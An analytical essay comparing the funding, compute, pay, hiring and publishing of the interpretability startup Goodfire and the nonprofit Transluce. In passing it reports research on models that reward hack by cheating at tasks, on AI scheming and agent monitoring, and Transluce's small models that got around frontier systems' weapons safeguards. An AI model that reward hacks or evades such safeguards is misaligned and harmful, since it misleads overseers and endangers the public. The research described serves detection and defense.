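This is a good argument for independence from developers, but a weaker one for nonprofits in particular. Accounting firms, for example, audit other companies for profit. The program that will put Transluce staff inside OpenAI has also admitted Goodfire, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Still, Goodfire has more to lose than Transluce from a harsh report on a developer. Anthropic owns some of Goodfire's shares, and Goodfire may want to sell monitoring tools to frontier developers, one of which might buy the company. Transluce has no shareholders and said in November 2026 that it had never done a paid evaluation, though personal donations from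 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic made up more than a third of its 2025 revenue.

Donations are supposed to protect this freedom. When Transluce wrote its appeal, it earned about 20% of its funding from products and services, and it wanted to grow this revenue into "a sustainable business." Donations would subsidize public service work "even when commercial incentives diverge." But these aims conflict, because frontier developers already use Docent, and a lab that depended on such customers for its salaries would find it harder to publish something they disliked. Donations protect Transluce only while they cover enough of its budget that it can afford to lose a customer.

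### Donors, companies and governments

Donors have their own aims. The MacArthur Foundation agrees that developers cannot be relied on to establish and maintain audits, and its five-year technology strategy is to strengthen democratic oversight through evaluation, auditing and accountability. Transluce's investigations fit that strategy well, but the foundation has a less obvious reason to fund a study of how neurons combine to do arithmetic. A lab that wants the grant may drift toward the work the strategy describes, much as a company drifts toward what its customers want.

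A lab can protect itself by having many donors, but this is hard in a field with few large ones. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, says that many of its top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source, such as the foundation Good Ventures. A dollar from another donor can therefore allow such a lab to take roughly one more from Good Ventures, while a lab that can't raise the outside dollar goes without both.

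Grants can also be slow, which matters when investigating an incident like the one METR examined requires hundreds of thousands of dollars of compute at short notice. Grant money is limited too, so money that goes to Transluce is not available to METR or AVERI.

Companies also give tools away. Rosu and Wang released the code for their auditor, and Anthropic had already published Petri, an auditing tool that anyone can use and modify. This makes business sense when a free tool helps the company hire or makes customers trust its main product. The public gets the same benefit from a free tool whoever made it. But the company decides what to release, and it is unlikely to choose a tool that mostly exposes faults in its own products. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, argues that AI safety has made too little use of commercial markets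 and lists interpretability among the opportunities. In the invented example, this would mean looking harder for customers who can pay $120,000.

Governments traditionally pay for public goods through taxes. Transluce already works as a contractor to the EU AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under European law. Governments can also require developers to pay. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This should create a market where there was hardly any before. However, the developer hires the auditor, which gives the auditor an incentive to please the developer in order to be hired again. A compliance audit also checks whether a company followed the rules, not whether researchers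 understand its model.

Even if auditors are paid for their work, someone has to build the tools they share. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recommends a market of evaluators supported by public tools, accreditation and clear guidelines. Under that plan, a lab like Transluce would supply tools to commercial auditors, and a government or donor would cover whatever costs the auditors didn't.

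Openness has drawbacks that proponents of the public-goods argument tend to overlook. A commenter on Transluce's founding letter warned that people will game any metric they can get hold of, whereas a lab that runs the test as a service at least knows how many times a developer has tried it. MINT Research notes that Google DeepMind researchers, describing a system for outside testing, stressed that Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) describes a more general tension between sharing advances in safety and limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities. Transluce faced this tension when it trained small models that found ways around the safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in every frontier system it tested, because such models are hard to share safely.

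### What failure would look like

Two researchers at frontier developers supported the Manifund appeal in comments. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, first author of its interpretability team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), wrote that Transluce has a knack for identifying important problems early. His examples included Docent, work on training models to explain internal activity directly, and the argument that ordinary neurons are good enough for tracing a model's computations. Ethan Perez, whom Transluce lists as working at Anthropic, called its work "among the best safety research out there" and praised its automated search for model failures.

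Both men know the field, and their employers use Docent, so their praise is some evidence of the lab's quality. But Nanda praised the lab for being early, which doesn't show that it can keep pace with the companies. A small lab might spot a problem and publish a first attempt at solving it, which richer teams then improve on. Such a lab would not match the companies, but it would contribute more than just the work nobody else wants to do. Neither comment addresses whether Transluce makes developers more accountable, and researchers at two of those developers are not the best people to judge that.

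Transluce told donors that the failure it mainly foresees is "being moderately successful but not doing enough to move the needle." Its tools might attract users without changing how people understand AI systems, or its methods might improve more slowly than the models they are meant to oversee.

This would be hard to notice from outside, because Docent's wide use is to be expected whether Transluce is succeeding or failing in the way it describes. A company in that position would eventually have to answer to investors who want a large return, whereas a nonprofit can continue as long as its donors are content. Steinhardt has at least published a plan for the oversight model, with stages he compares to the progression from GPT-1 to GPT-4, so outsiders can check whether each stage works. In its appeal, Transluce offered donors no comparable test of whether its work had changed a developer's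 decision.

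## How large the gap in money and compute is

Goodfire and Transluce started out with almost the same amount of money. Goodfire's $7 million seed round dates from August 16, 2024, according to Founder Lodge's startup directory entry, *Goodfire*. Transluce took in $6.9 million in its first tax year, which ran from late May to the end of December 2024, according to the tax return that Siviq reproduces. The gap has opened since then. Goodfire has raised another $200 million, while Transluce has set itself a target of $11 million for one year. The size of the gap depends a good deal on how it is measured.

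### Goodfire's $207 million

Menlo Ventures led Goodfire's $50 million Series A in April 2025. Anthropic, Lightspeed Venture Partners, B Capital, Wing, Work-Bench and South Park Commons also invested. Goodfire planned to spend the money on research and on developing Ember, its steering product, with customers. SiliconANGLE's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025) reports that the company also wanted new methods for studying reasoning and image models.

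On February 5, 2026, Goodfire announced its next round, a $150 million Series B led by B Capital at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Menlo, Lightspeed, Wing and South Park Commons invested again, and new investors included DFJ Growth, Juniper Ventures, Salesforce Ventures and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Founder Lodge lists no later round, which leaves Goodfire's total funding at $207 million.

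Investors paid $150 million for a stake in Goodfire at a valuation of $1.25 billion. If that valuation includes the new cash, as quoted valuations usually do, they bought 12% of the company. The other 88% would be worth $1.1 billion at the same price, but that isn't cash Goodfire can spend on computing. The valuation matters mainly for the next round, because it determines how much of the company Goodfire would have to sell. Raising another $150 million would take another 12% at $1.25 billion, but only 3% at $5 billion, the low end of what OpenAI explored paying for the company, according to The Information.

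### Transluce's first accounts and its target

A US charity has to make its tax return, Form 990, available to the public, whereas a private company like Goodfire can keep its accounts private. The nonprofit Transluce, which gives its registered name as Clarity AI Research Inc., has only one return in Siviq, covering its first seven months. Donations made up $6.87 million of its $6.91 million in revenue, and it earned nothing from products or services.

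Transluce had seven employees in that period and spent $1.7 million, including $789,000 on salaries and benefits and $483,000 (28%) on information technology. The technology figure is the closest public proxy for its compute spending, though it presumably includes ordinary software too.

At the end of 2024, Transluce still had about $5.2 million in cash, roughly three quarters of what it had raised and enough to last nearly two more years at the same rate of spending. A shortage of money therefore can't have held the lab back in its first year. The more likely constraint was the time it took to hire people and set up, as in most new organizations.

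Its plans soon outgrew that cash. In the Manifund appeal, which went up around the end of 2025, Transluce set its $11 million target, nearly four times its annual rate of spending in 2024. It hoped to raise $2 million of this on Manifund and the rest elsewhere. The appeal also included a rough split, which would work out as follows for the whole $11 million:

| Use | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
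| Existing research: more engineers, ten times the compute budget, an infrastructure team | 60% | $6.6 million |
| Evaluating new models and risks of acute public concern | 15% | $1.65 million |
| Governance, including standards for evaluators | 10% | $1.1 million |
| New research, such as how groups of AI agents fail | 10% | $1.1 million |
| Overhead, such as the office and legal work | 5% | $0.55 million |

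Transluce's overhead figure looks low. The lab spent $516,000 on management and fundraising in seven months of 2024, when it was much smaller, although it may define overhead more narrowly than the tax form does.

The first row gives a rough idea of Transluce's compute budget. If $6.6 million has to cover the engineers' salaries and ten times the old compute budget, the old budget must have been below $660,000 a year. But the lab spent more than that on information technology in 2024, at an annual rate of about $810,000. Perhaps much of that wasn't compute, or Transluce planned to take more than a year to reach the tenfold increase. In either case, the lab was spending hundreds of thousands of dollars a year on compute and hoped to spend several million.

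There is no public record of whether Transluce reached its target. Its independence policy lists the shares of 2025 revenue that came from employees of AI developers, but not the total. Earned revenue grew from nothing in 2024 to about 20% of the lab's funding by the time of the appeal. None of its 2025 revenue came from AI developers as organizations, so the paying customers were presumably other businesses and public bodies. A fifth of $11 million would be $2.2 million, about as much as two of Goodfire's smaller seven-figure contracts could bring in.

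### Working out the ratio

Goodfire has raised $207 million in total, and Transluce wanted $11 million for one year. If Goodfire spreads its capital over three years, it has $69 million a year, roughly 6 times what Transluce wanted. Dividing $207 million by $11 million gives about 19 to 1, which exaggerates the gap because Goodfire's capital has to last for several years.

The three-year spending period is an assumption. Goodfire raised its Series A eight months after its seed round and its Series B ten months after that, so it may plan to spend faster. Transluce may also have raised less than it hoped.

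| What is compared | Goodfire | Transluce | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised in 2024 | $7 million | $6.9 million | 1 to 1 |
| All capital raised, against a one-year target | $207 million | $11 million | 19 to 1 |
| Capital per year over two years, against the target | $104 million | $11 million | 9 to 1 |
| Capital per year over three years, against the target | $69 million | $11 million | 6 to 1 |
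| Capital per year over three years, against half the target | $69 million | $5.5 million | 13 to 1 |

None of these figures include Goodfire's revenue from customers. Eleven contracts at $1 million each would equal Transluce's entire target, so 6 to 1 probably understates the gap.

The figures also cover work other than interpretability, including Transluce's evaluations and Goodfire's work adapting customers' models. Outsiders can't tell how much of Goodfire's $69 million a year would go to research comparable to Transluce's.

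### What compute buys

To study a model, a lab first has to run it. Llama 3.1 8B has eight billion parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on one good graphics chip. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, so a lab needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each just to load it.

Next the lab records the model's internal activity. Recording one point in Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 numbers for each token of text, which take up about 8 kilobytes. A billion tokens take up about 8 terabytes, or about 260 terabytes if the lab records one point in each of the model's 32 layers. A lab can avoid storing this data by training its autoencoders while the model runs, but then it has to run the model again for every new batch of autoencoders. Goodfire has the money to record activity on a much larger scale, and in February 2026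 it published an account of collecting activity from a trillion-parameter model.

Many experiments require a separate run for each part of the model. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) describes a Goodfire method called SPD, which removes components one at a time to find out which affect the output. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons. If each run cost ten cents, a hypothetical price, testing every neuron would cost about $46,000, which either organization could afford. Testing every pair of neurons would take more than 100 billion runs, which neither could afford. Past a certain point, a sixfold advantage in money doesn't help much, and a lab needs a better way to decide which experiments to skip.

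Researchers rarely publish what their experiments cost, but Goodfire did for its hallucination experiment. Scoring answers with probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for the alternative. The alternative would have cost 71% of what Transluce spent on information technology in 2024, and the probes less than 1%. These figures cover only the scoring, not the Gemini labels needed to train the probes. Using probes cut the scoring cost about ninetyfold, a far bigger difference than any of the ratios between the two budgets.

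Goodfire's early work also suggests that a lab with a few million dollars can do serious work on a very large open-weight model. SiliconANGLE reported in April 2025 that the company had already released an autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B and two for R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Goodfire released them before announcing its Series A, and its only earlier round was the $7 million seed.

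Other projects use as much compute as a lab can give them. For Transluce's proposed oversight model, twice the compute would allow roughly twice the training data. Investigations can also be expensive. METR's reading of the Hugging Face transcripts cost $400,000. Goodfire would spend that much in about two days at $69 million a year, and Transluce in about two weeks at $11 million. A lab of Transluce's size could fund one such investigation itself, but several in a year would seriously disrupt its other plans.

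Goodfire does not publish its compute budget. If it spent 28% of its money on compute, the share that Transluce spent on information technology in 2024, its budget would be nearly $20 million a year. That is about 24 times Transluce's 2024 rate, but only about four times Transluce's compute budget if it rose to $5 million. On these rough numbers, that tenfold increase would narrow the gap more than anything else in the appeal.

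### Compute that others pay for

Nonprofits get some compute free, and their budgets may not show it. Transluce's policy allows it to accept computing credits that lower the cost of an evaluation or related research. It discloses these credits in the research that uses them, not as an annual total that could be added to the $11 million.

The gifts that donors have made public are fairly small. In August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its service for training open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, reports in *Financial Transparency* that OpenAI gave it access to ChatGPT Pro and the coding tool Codex in March 2026, which MATS valued at $120,000. Together, the two gifts would equal about 1.5% of Transluce's target, but about a fifth of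 its annualized 2024 spending on information technology.

Credits are also less useful than cash, because a lab can spend them only on what the donor sells. A lab could use a ChatGPT subscription to write code or propose names for features, but it would still have to rent chips to train an autoencoder on an open-weight model.

Developers may also pay for the compute that outside researchers use on their premises. The Transluce staff who join OpenAI for six weeks will presumably not pay for the machines they use there. Such access could be worth more than any published gift of credits, but it ends when the assessment does, and Transluce can't use it to study whatever it likes.

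### How much donors can pay

Some nonprofits now receive much larger sums than Transluce asked for. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving granted $22.7 million to Epoch AI, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Epoch collects data on AI and builds benchmarks, but does not do interpretability. Coefficient Giving has given it about $47.8 million since 2022, including $600,000 for compute in July 2026. The compute grant alone was more than Transluce spent on all information technology in 2024.

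Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. If the grant lasts three years, it is worth $12 million a year, slightly more than Transluce's $11 million target from all sources. This suggests that a lab can raise more than Transluce is seeking and still be a nonprofit.

Nonprofits that specialize in interpretability tend to receive less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to wealthy donors such as Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, expects to distribute $63.64 million in its main 2026 round. Simplex, a small group that studies models' internals, is to receive $647,000. Timaeus, which studies how a model's internal structure develops during training, is to receive $513,000, plus $316,000 that the fund marks separately. Together, these grants total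 about 2% of the round. In 2024 the fund recommended $133,000 for Decode Research, the group behind the Neuronpedia catalogue. Transluce does not appear in the main rounds from 2024 to 2026, though it may not have applied.

Donors might have a good reason for this, except where the work has no customers. If investors are willing to put $200 million into one interpretability company, a donor could reasonably conclude that the subject has enough money and give to something investors ignore.

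Much more money may be coming. Stan reports a forecast by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that people made rich by AI will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. A thousandth of that would be $40 million, more than three times Transluce's target. However, the forecast depends on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their planned stock listings. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how much those companies are worth.

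Goodfire's investors would also probably pay less for its shares if enthusiasm for AI faded. But Goodfire already has the $150 million from its last round, and investors cannot take it back if its share price falls. A lab that raises money one year at a time would feel a drop in donations much sooner. Epoch partly protects itself by holding shares in AI and chip companies as part of a diversified portfolio, so that it has more to spend if AI advances quickly. Transluce bans itself from holding shares in AI developers, so its savings won't grow along with the companies it studies.

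### Grants that led to companies

Donors have also funded commercial interpretability work. In April 2023 the researcher Jessica Rumbelow received $195,000 to start an organization that would build interpretability tools, according to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow*. The fund's current team made the grant while working under the Long-Term Future Fund. The organization became Leap Laboratories, a startup. Rumbelow planned to automate interpretability methods so that they would work on many kinds of models, and to pay for long-term research by selling commercial applications.

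The $195,000 grant was about 3% of the size of Goodfire's seed round sixteen months later. But it came when there was little to show an investor, and that much money can pay one or two people for a year while they find out whether an idea works. The donors knew about the commercial plan and judged that a company was a reasonable way to get the research done.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against the people using them, evidently kept receiving donor support after it became a company. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $251,000 for Apollo, with the nonprofit Rethink Priorities listed as the receiving charity. In 2026 the fund recommended $315,000 to Apollo Research PBC, a public benefit corporation.

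Philanthropic money for AI safety can't all be counted as money for nonprofits, because some of it pays for the earliest and riskiest stage of a business. Venture investors can buy in later, when they have more evidence. If the company is then sold for a large sum, a fund that paid for its first year with an ordinary grant gets none of the proceeds to give to future applicants.

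## Pay, hiring and where researchers go

Goodfire has roughly six times as much money to spend each year as Transluce, but it advertises lower salaries. Goodfire offers $200,000 to $400,000 a year plus equity for a Research Scientist, while Transluce offers $250,000 to $500,000 plus benefits for a Research Scientist/Research Engineer. Anthropic advertises higher pay than either, with a base salary of $315,000 to $560,000 plus equity for a Research Scientist, Interpretability.

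Transluce also pays far more than at least one other nonprofit. Apollo Research, a London organization that was still a nonprofit in the fall of 2025, offered £100,000 to £200,000 in its *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* (2025) advertisement, though that job involved testing models rather than studying their internals. Location probably explains part of the difference, since London salaries tend to be lower than San Francisco's.

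| Employer | Role | Advertised salary | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, San Francisco | Interpretability research scientist | $315,000–$560,000 | Yes |
| Transluce, San Francisco | Research scientist or engineer | $250,000–$500,000 | No |
| Goodfire, San Francisco | Research scientist | $200,000–$400,000 | Yes |
| Apollo Research, London | Evaluations scientist or engineer | about $135,000–$270,000 | None listed |

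These ranges are only a rough guide to what people earn. Transluce's range includes senior researchers who plan and lead projects, whereas Goodfire advertises at least some senior jobs separately. For example, Goodfire's *Research Lead, Training* (2026) advertisement offers $400,000 to $600,000 plus equity. Comparing the minimums is therefore fairer than comparing the maximums, and Transluce's minimum is $50,000 higher.

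The pay difference is larger in jobs that involve working with outsiders, although these jobs are less alike. Goodfire advertises $220,000 to $315,000 plus equity for a *Forward Deployed Research Scientist, Life Sciences*. Transluce offers $310,000 to $500,000 to an engineer who will answer urgent questions for policymakers, civil society groups and frontier developers.

Transluce's 2024 tax return isn't enough to confirm what its researchers earn. The reported pay and benefits would average about $193,000 a year for each of the seven employees if everyone had worked all seven months, which is unlikely in a new lab. Goodfire advertised the same salary range for research scientists before and after its $150 million Series B, so it hasn't used the new money to match Transluce's pay.

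### What equity could be worth

A researcher who accepts Goodfire's lower salary also gets a chance at a large payout. At the $1.25 billion valuation from the company's last round, a grant of 0.1% of its shares would be worth $1.25 million on paper. The 0.1% is a made-up example, because Goodfire's job advertisements don't give a figure. Startups usually hand over such shares gradually, often over four years, so someone who leaves after one year keeps about a quarter.

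Goodfire will probably issue new shares to raise more money before any sale. The researcher then has the same number of shares, but they make up a smaller part of the company, an effect called dilution. If new investors pay $150 million for 12% of the company, the researcher's part becomes:

0.1% × (1 − 0.12) = 0.088%

| What happens to Goodfire | Value of the grant | Per year over four years |
|---|---|---|
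| It sells for $5 billion | $4.4 million | $1.1 million |
| It sells for $1.25 billion | about $1.1 million | about $275,000 |
| It sells for $300 million | $0 | $0 |
| It fails | $0 | $0 |

The $300 million sale leaves the researcher with nothing because venture investors, who in this example would have put in $357 million by then, usually have the right to recover their investment before employees receive anything. The researcher would also owe tax on any gain. Many startups grant options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, and a researcher who held them would have to pay that price too.

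Whether this beats Transluce's offer depends on the chance of a sale. The midpoint of Transluce's salary range is $375,000 and Goodfire's is $300,000, a difference of $300,000 over four years. If Goodfire either sells for $5 billion or fails, the equity makes up the difference on average once the chance of a sale is above about 7% ($300,000 divided by the $4.4 million the equity would be worth). With a grant of 0.01%, the chance would have to be above 68%. Most people who depend on their salary would want a better chance than these break-even figures before giving up certain pay.

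It also depends on when someone joins. Since OpenAI's approach, Goodfire may price new grants at a valuation closer to $5 billion. If so, later recruits would need a much larger sale for their shares to quadruple in value.

Transluce cannot offer employees shares because it is a charity, which may be why its salary range is higher than Goodfire's.

However, some of the equity wealth that makes OpenAI and Anthropic hard to outbid probably helps pay salaries at Transluce. Employees of both companies are major donors to Transluce, and Anthropic offers to match shares that its employees give to charity.

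### How fast they are growing

Transluce had seven employees in 2024. By April 2026 it had 15 and was aiming for more than 30, according to its advertisement *Operations Generalist* (2026). In September it had 20 and wanted more than 40 within a year, according to its *People Operations Manager* (2026). Until then, nobody there had worked full time on hiring and staff matters.

Between April and September, Transluce grew by about one person a month. To reach 40 people, it would have to hire about 50% faster, even if nobody left. Twenty more researchers, paid at the bottom of the advertised range, would cost $5 million a year before benefits. That is nearly half of Transluce's $11 million fundraising target, although some of the new hires will be in lower-paid jobs.

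Goodfire's headcount is harder to establish. The job board Fast AI Jobs counted 25 open roles at Goodfire in July 2026, more than Transluce's total staff in September 2026. Companies sometimes leave advertisements up for months, so the count is better evidence of Goodfire's hiring plans than of how quickly it is growing. Goodfire has also expanded beyond San Francisco, with an office in New York and at least one senior researcher in London.

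### Researchers who joined Goodfire

According to Contrary Research, which is part of a venture capital firm, Goodfire chief scientist Tom McGrath left Google in March 2024 for South Park Commons, a community for technologists deciding what to do next. He met Eric Ho and Dan Balsam after writing a document that matched many of their views. On this account, he had already left Google, so Goodfire didn't outbid it for him.

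Nick Cammarata, who wrote Goodfire's essay on clean neurons, is a former OpenAI researcher. When OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Buying Goodfire would have been one way for OpenAI to rehire him and bring in his colleagues. A developer that wanted Transluce's researchers would have to recruit them one at a time.

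Lee Sharkey's move bears more directly on how nonprofits compete, because he came from one, Apollo Research, which he had co-founded. In December 2024 he was its chief strategy officer and head of interpretability. Apollo's *18-month update* (2024) argued that most interpretability research followed the same directions as the frontier companies. Apollo thought a group outside those companies should improve the methods and look for their weaknesses, and wrote, "We would like to become that organization."

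Sharkey's team was developing parameter decomposition, a method that splits a model's parameters into simple parts that each carry out a piece of the computation. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, don't show how a model computes its features. At that point Apollo had focused on toy models built to test the method.

Sharkey and his Apollo colleague Lucius Bushnaq now continue this research at Goodfire, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*. The research led to SPD, Goodfire's method of removing components one at a time. So donors helped pay for the early, uncertain stage of a method that a venture-backed company now develops.

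Not everyone who worked on interpretability at Apollo followed them. Stefan Heimersheim, who had also worked on parameter decomposition, went to FAR AI, left in February 2026, and is now at Google DeepMind, according to FAR AI's profile *Stefan Heimersheim*. Nix Goldowsky-Dill, listed as a coauthor of an interpretability paper on the Alignment Forum's *Apollo Research (org)* page, was on Apollo's evaluations team by October 2025.

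Apollo said in its advertisement from that month that it was not hiring for interpretability roles. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes research on scheming, monitoring of coding agents and governance, but no interpretability team. Neither document gives a reason for the change. Apollo Research (2026) said it became a public benefit corporation in January 2026 because demand for its safety research was growing quickly and it expected that a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand at scale. As a company, Apollo can also offer its staff equity.

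According to Apollo's 2024 update, its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising and still lacked recurring donors of at least $1 million. They also wanted to pay "less uncompetitive salaries to attract and retain talent." Low pay evidently hadn't stopped Apollo from hiring, since it had recruited five people in the previous six months, all of them its first choices, but keeping senior researchers may have been harder.

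### Why people choose Transluce

Transluce has hired from the same places. In December 2024, Daniel Johnson (2024) announced on X that he had left Google DeepMind for Transluce to build open technology for anticipating new AI behaviors. Neil Chowdhury, a member of the founding team, previously worked on safety at OpenAI, according to MATS. Conrad Stosz, the head of governance, once led the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and has worked on AI policy in the White House, Congress and the Defense Department.

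Transluce has said that it regularly competes with top AI labs for talent and wins. Johnson's move is good evidence that it sometimes wins, since he gave up a job at one of those labs. Chowdhury's is weaker evidence, because it isn't clear whether he had a competing offer. Stosz came from policy, and a frontier developer might or might not have been interested in him. A few examples can't show that this happens regularly, and Transluce made the claim while asking donors for money.

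The most useful figure would be how often people with offers from both Transluce and a frontier developer choose Transluce. If three out of ten such people chose Transluce, the lab could truthfully say that it competes and wins, even though it loses most of the time. It would also help to know how long people stay, because a lab that loses excellent researchers to OpenAI after two years is partly training OpenAI's staff.

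Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, promotes Transluce's jobs to his audience. On the recruiting page, *Transluce*, he writes that the people best suited to this kind of research usually go to the frontier developers, but that Transluce's staff strongly believe an independent third party should audit the models. Although the page is meant to recruit, this is a plausible reason to choose Transluce, because Anthropic can pay researchers more but can't employ them as independent auditors of its own models.

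Academic ties probably help with hiring too. Steinhardt has kept his post at Berkeley, and Goodfire has professors on leave. Sharkey has offered to mentor researchers through MATS, as have Transluce's founders, according to MATS's *Sarah Schwettmann, Jacob Steinhardt*. This lets both organizations work with promising people before they look for permanent jobs. Some candidates will also care how much of their work they can publish.

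Office rules could matter as much as any of this to someone with a long commute or small children. Goodfire wants people in the office five days a week, except for one remote week a month. Transluce asks for four days a week, and Anthropic for at least a quarter of the time.

Developers have an advantage in attracting researchers who want to study the internals of the strongest models. In its advertisement, Anthropic cites its team's work on the internals of Sonnet and Haiku, two of its commercial models. Embedded assessments give some Transluce and Goodfire staff temporary access to OpenAI, and also introduce them to a possible future employer. OpenAI's rules for the program include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, presumably to discourage researchers from being lenient toward a company they hope to join.

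## What gets published, opened and sold

Researchers at Goodfire and Transluce can expect to publish, and both organizations put papers online for free. Goodfire co-founder Dan Balsam said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that the company had "published nearly all of our research." But using a method from a paper may also require code, trained tools and a lot of computing, and Goodfire sells much of that.

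### Papers

Transluce put 16 publicly available items on its research page in 2026, from technical papers to short posts by volunteers on its incident blog.

A competitor could use some of Goodfire's free papers. One of them, *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), describes probes that detect when a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire sells probes as safety filters, so the paper comes close to describing one of its products.

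The November 2026 paper by Tigges and colleagues comes with a public atlas of the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each one they studied. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Other researchers can download the same model and test this themselves.

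Balsam's "nearly all" is in some tension with what Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, acknowledged earlier in 2026, that the company was holding back some results on intentional design. Goodfire has at least published one technique of that kind, which it calls predictive data debugging. It is based on the idea that later training mostly makes a model's existing behaviors more or less likely and seldom adds new abilities. If so, the features active while a model reads a training example should predict what the example will reinforce. Researchers run the whole dataset through the model, look for features that training would strengthen unintentionally, and trace them to particular examples. They can then drop those examples or change the reward. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the two remedies worked about equally well and caused about the same amount of unintended damage.

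Nobody outside Goodfire can count its unpublished results, so "nearly all" is impossible to check.

### Trained tools that anyone can download

Goodfire launched Ember on December 23, 2024, and promised to release the sparse autoencoders behind Ember within weeks. It released them on January 10, 2025, for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, according to Goodfire's *Blog*. Anyone who can run one of these models can use the matching autoencoder to read and steer its features. The larger model takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a user needs at least two 80-gigabyte chips and the skill to set everything up.

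A researcher who has Goodfire's trained autoencoder can't repeat its training without the text, code and settings that Goodfire used. This is less of a problem than it would be for most scientific results, because users can test the autoencoder directly. For example, if a feature's label mentions biblical texts, a user can easily check whether the feature responds to them.

Transluce's closest equivalent is its set of neuron descriptions for Llama 3.1 8B, which it told donors people had downloaded more than 12,000 times. Downloads are a poor count of users, since one automated program can fetch the same file hundreds of times. But researchers at Anthropic were still using the descriptions two years after their release, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026).

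Shone and Dunlap also illustrate a limitation of the descriptions. One neuron in Llama pushes the model toward the word "John" both when the subject is the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. The published description doesn't mention John because it covers what makes the neuron fire, not what the neuron then contributes to the answer. Outsiders would have had a harder time finding this out if Transluce had restricted access to the descriptions.

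Goodfire calls its Llama autoencoders open source, and Transluce, a nonprofit lab, uses the same term for its tools. In the usual sense, an open-source license lets anyone use, change and resell the software. Some licenses also require anyone who distributes a changed version to publish the changes. Under a permissive license, which has no such requirement, Goodfire could improve one of Transluce's tools and sell the result without sharing its improvements. Transluce's appeal to donors doesn't name a license for any of its tools. Goodfire's Llama autoencoders are useful only with Llama, and Meta sets its own conditions for using that model. For example, companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission.

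### From Ember to Silico

Ember ran on Goodfire's servers. When a customer sent a request, Goodfire ran Llama with certain features turned up or down and returned the answer. A function called Auto Steer chose the features from a short written instruction. Customers could also make steering conditional, for instance by turning up the feature for refusing only when Ember detected signs of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model to ignore its safety rules.

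In another demonstration, Goodfire classified the sentiment of financial text using three features: "partial ownership stakes," "gradual improvement" and "business expansion." A simple decision tree built on them was right a modest 75% of the time, but a bank could read the entire rule on one page. Goodfire's early users included the Japanese company Rakuten, the AI testing startup Haize Labs and Apollo Research, then still a nonprofit.

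Steering with Ember was hard to get right because too little had no effect and too much produced gibberish. Balsam later explained on The Cognitive Revolution that this happened because Ember pushed the model's activity in a straight line, while models often arrange related concepts along a curve, such as the days of the week around a circle. A straight line from Monday to Friday passes through the middle of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any day. Goodfire now gets better results by following the curve.

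In April 2025 Goodfire described Ember as a general platform for many kinds of models, but by September 2026 the product menu on its website listed only versions of Ember's successor, Silico. This is a problem for software written for Ember. For example, Socket's *ember-inspect* page describes a package that connected Ember to Inspect, the British government's software for testing AI models. The package is free to install but needs a Goodfire key and a working Goodfire server, whereas the downloaded autoencoders will keep working whatever Goodfire does.

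In the spring of 2026, Goodfire introduced Silico, a research agent with interpretability tools. A user gives it a goal, and it plans experiments, runs them on a computer cluster and returns results the user can inspect. Silico's tools include probes, sparse autoencoders, causal analysis and data attribution (tracing a behavior back to training examples), according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*.

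Silico lets users inspect a model while they are still developing it. According to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, it can show whether a prediction depends on real knowledge, such as biology, or on an accident of the dataset. It also checks for general problems, such as too little training or a point in the network where information gets lost. The user can then change the training data, objective or architecture, or edit the model's parameters directly. One user had a reinforcement learning run that had collapsed, so that the model began every answer with the same token. The user restored some variety by editing the parameters, without restarting the run.

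Goodfire at first gave access to Silico only on request. It now charges $1,000 per user per month, with half off the first two months. Verdantix, a research firm, reports that individual researchers can download Silico for macOS, while companies can install a version on their own computers. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the price includes enough credit for five to ten autonomous experiments a week, which works out to roughly $23 to $46 per experiment. Customers can exchange credit for time on Goodfire's chips or use their own chips. Goodfire also has a grant program for researchers in AI safety and the life sciences.

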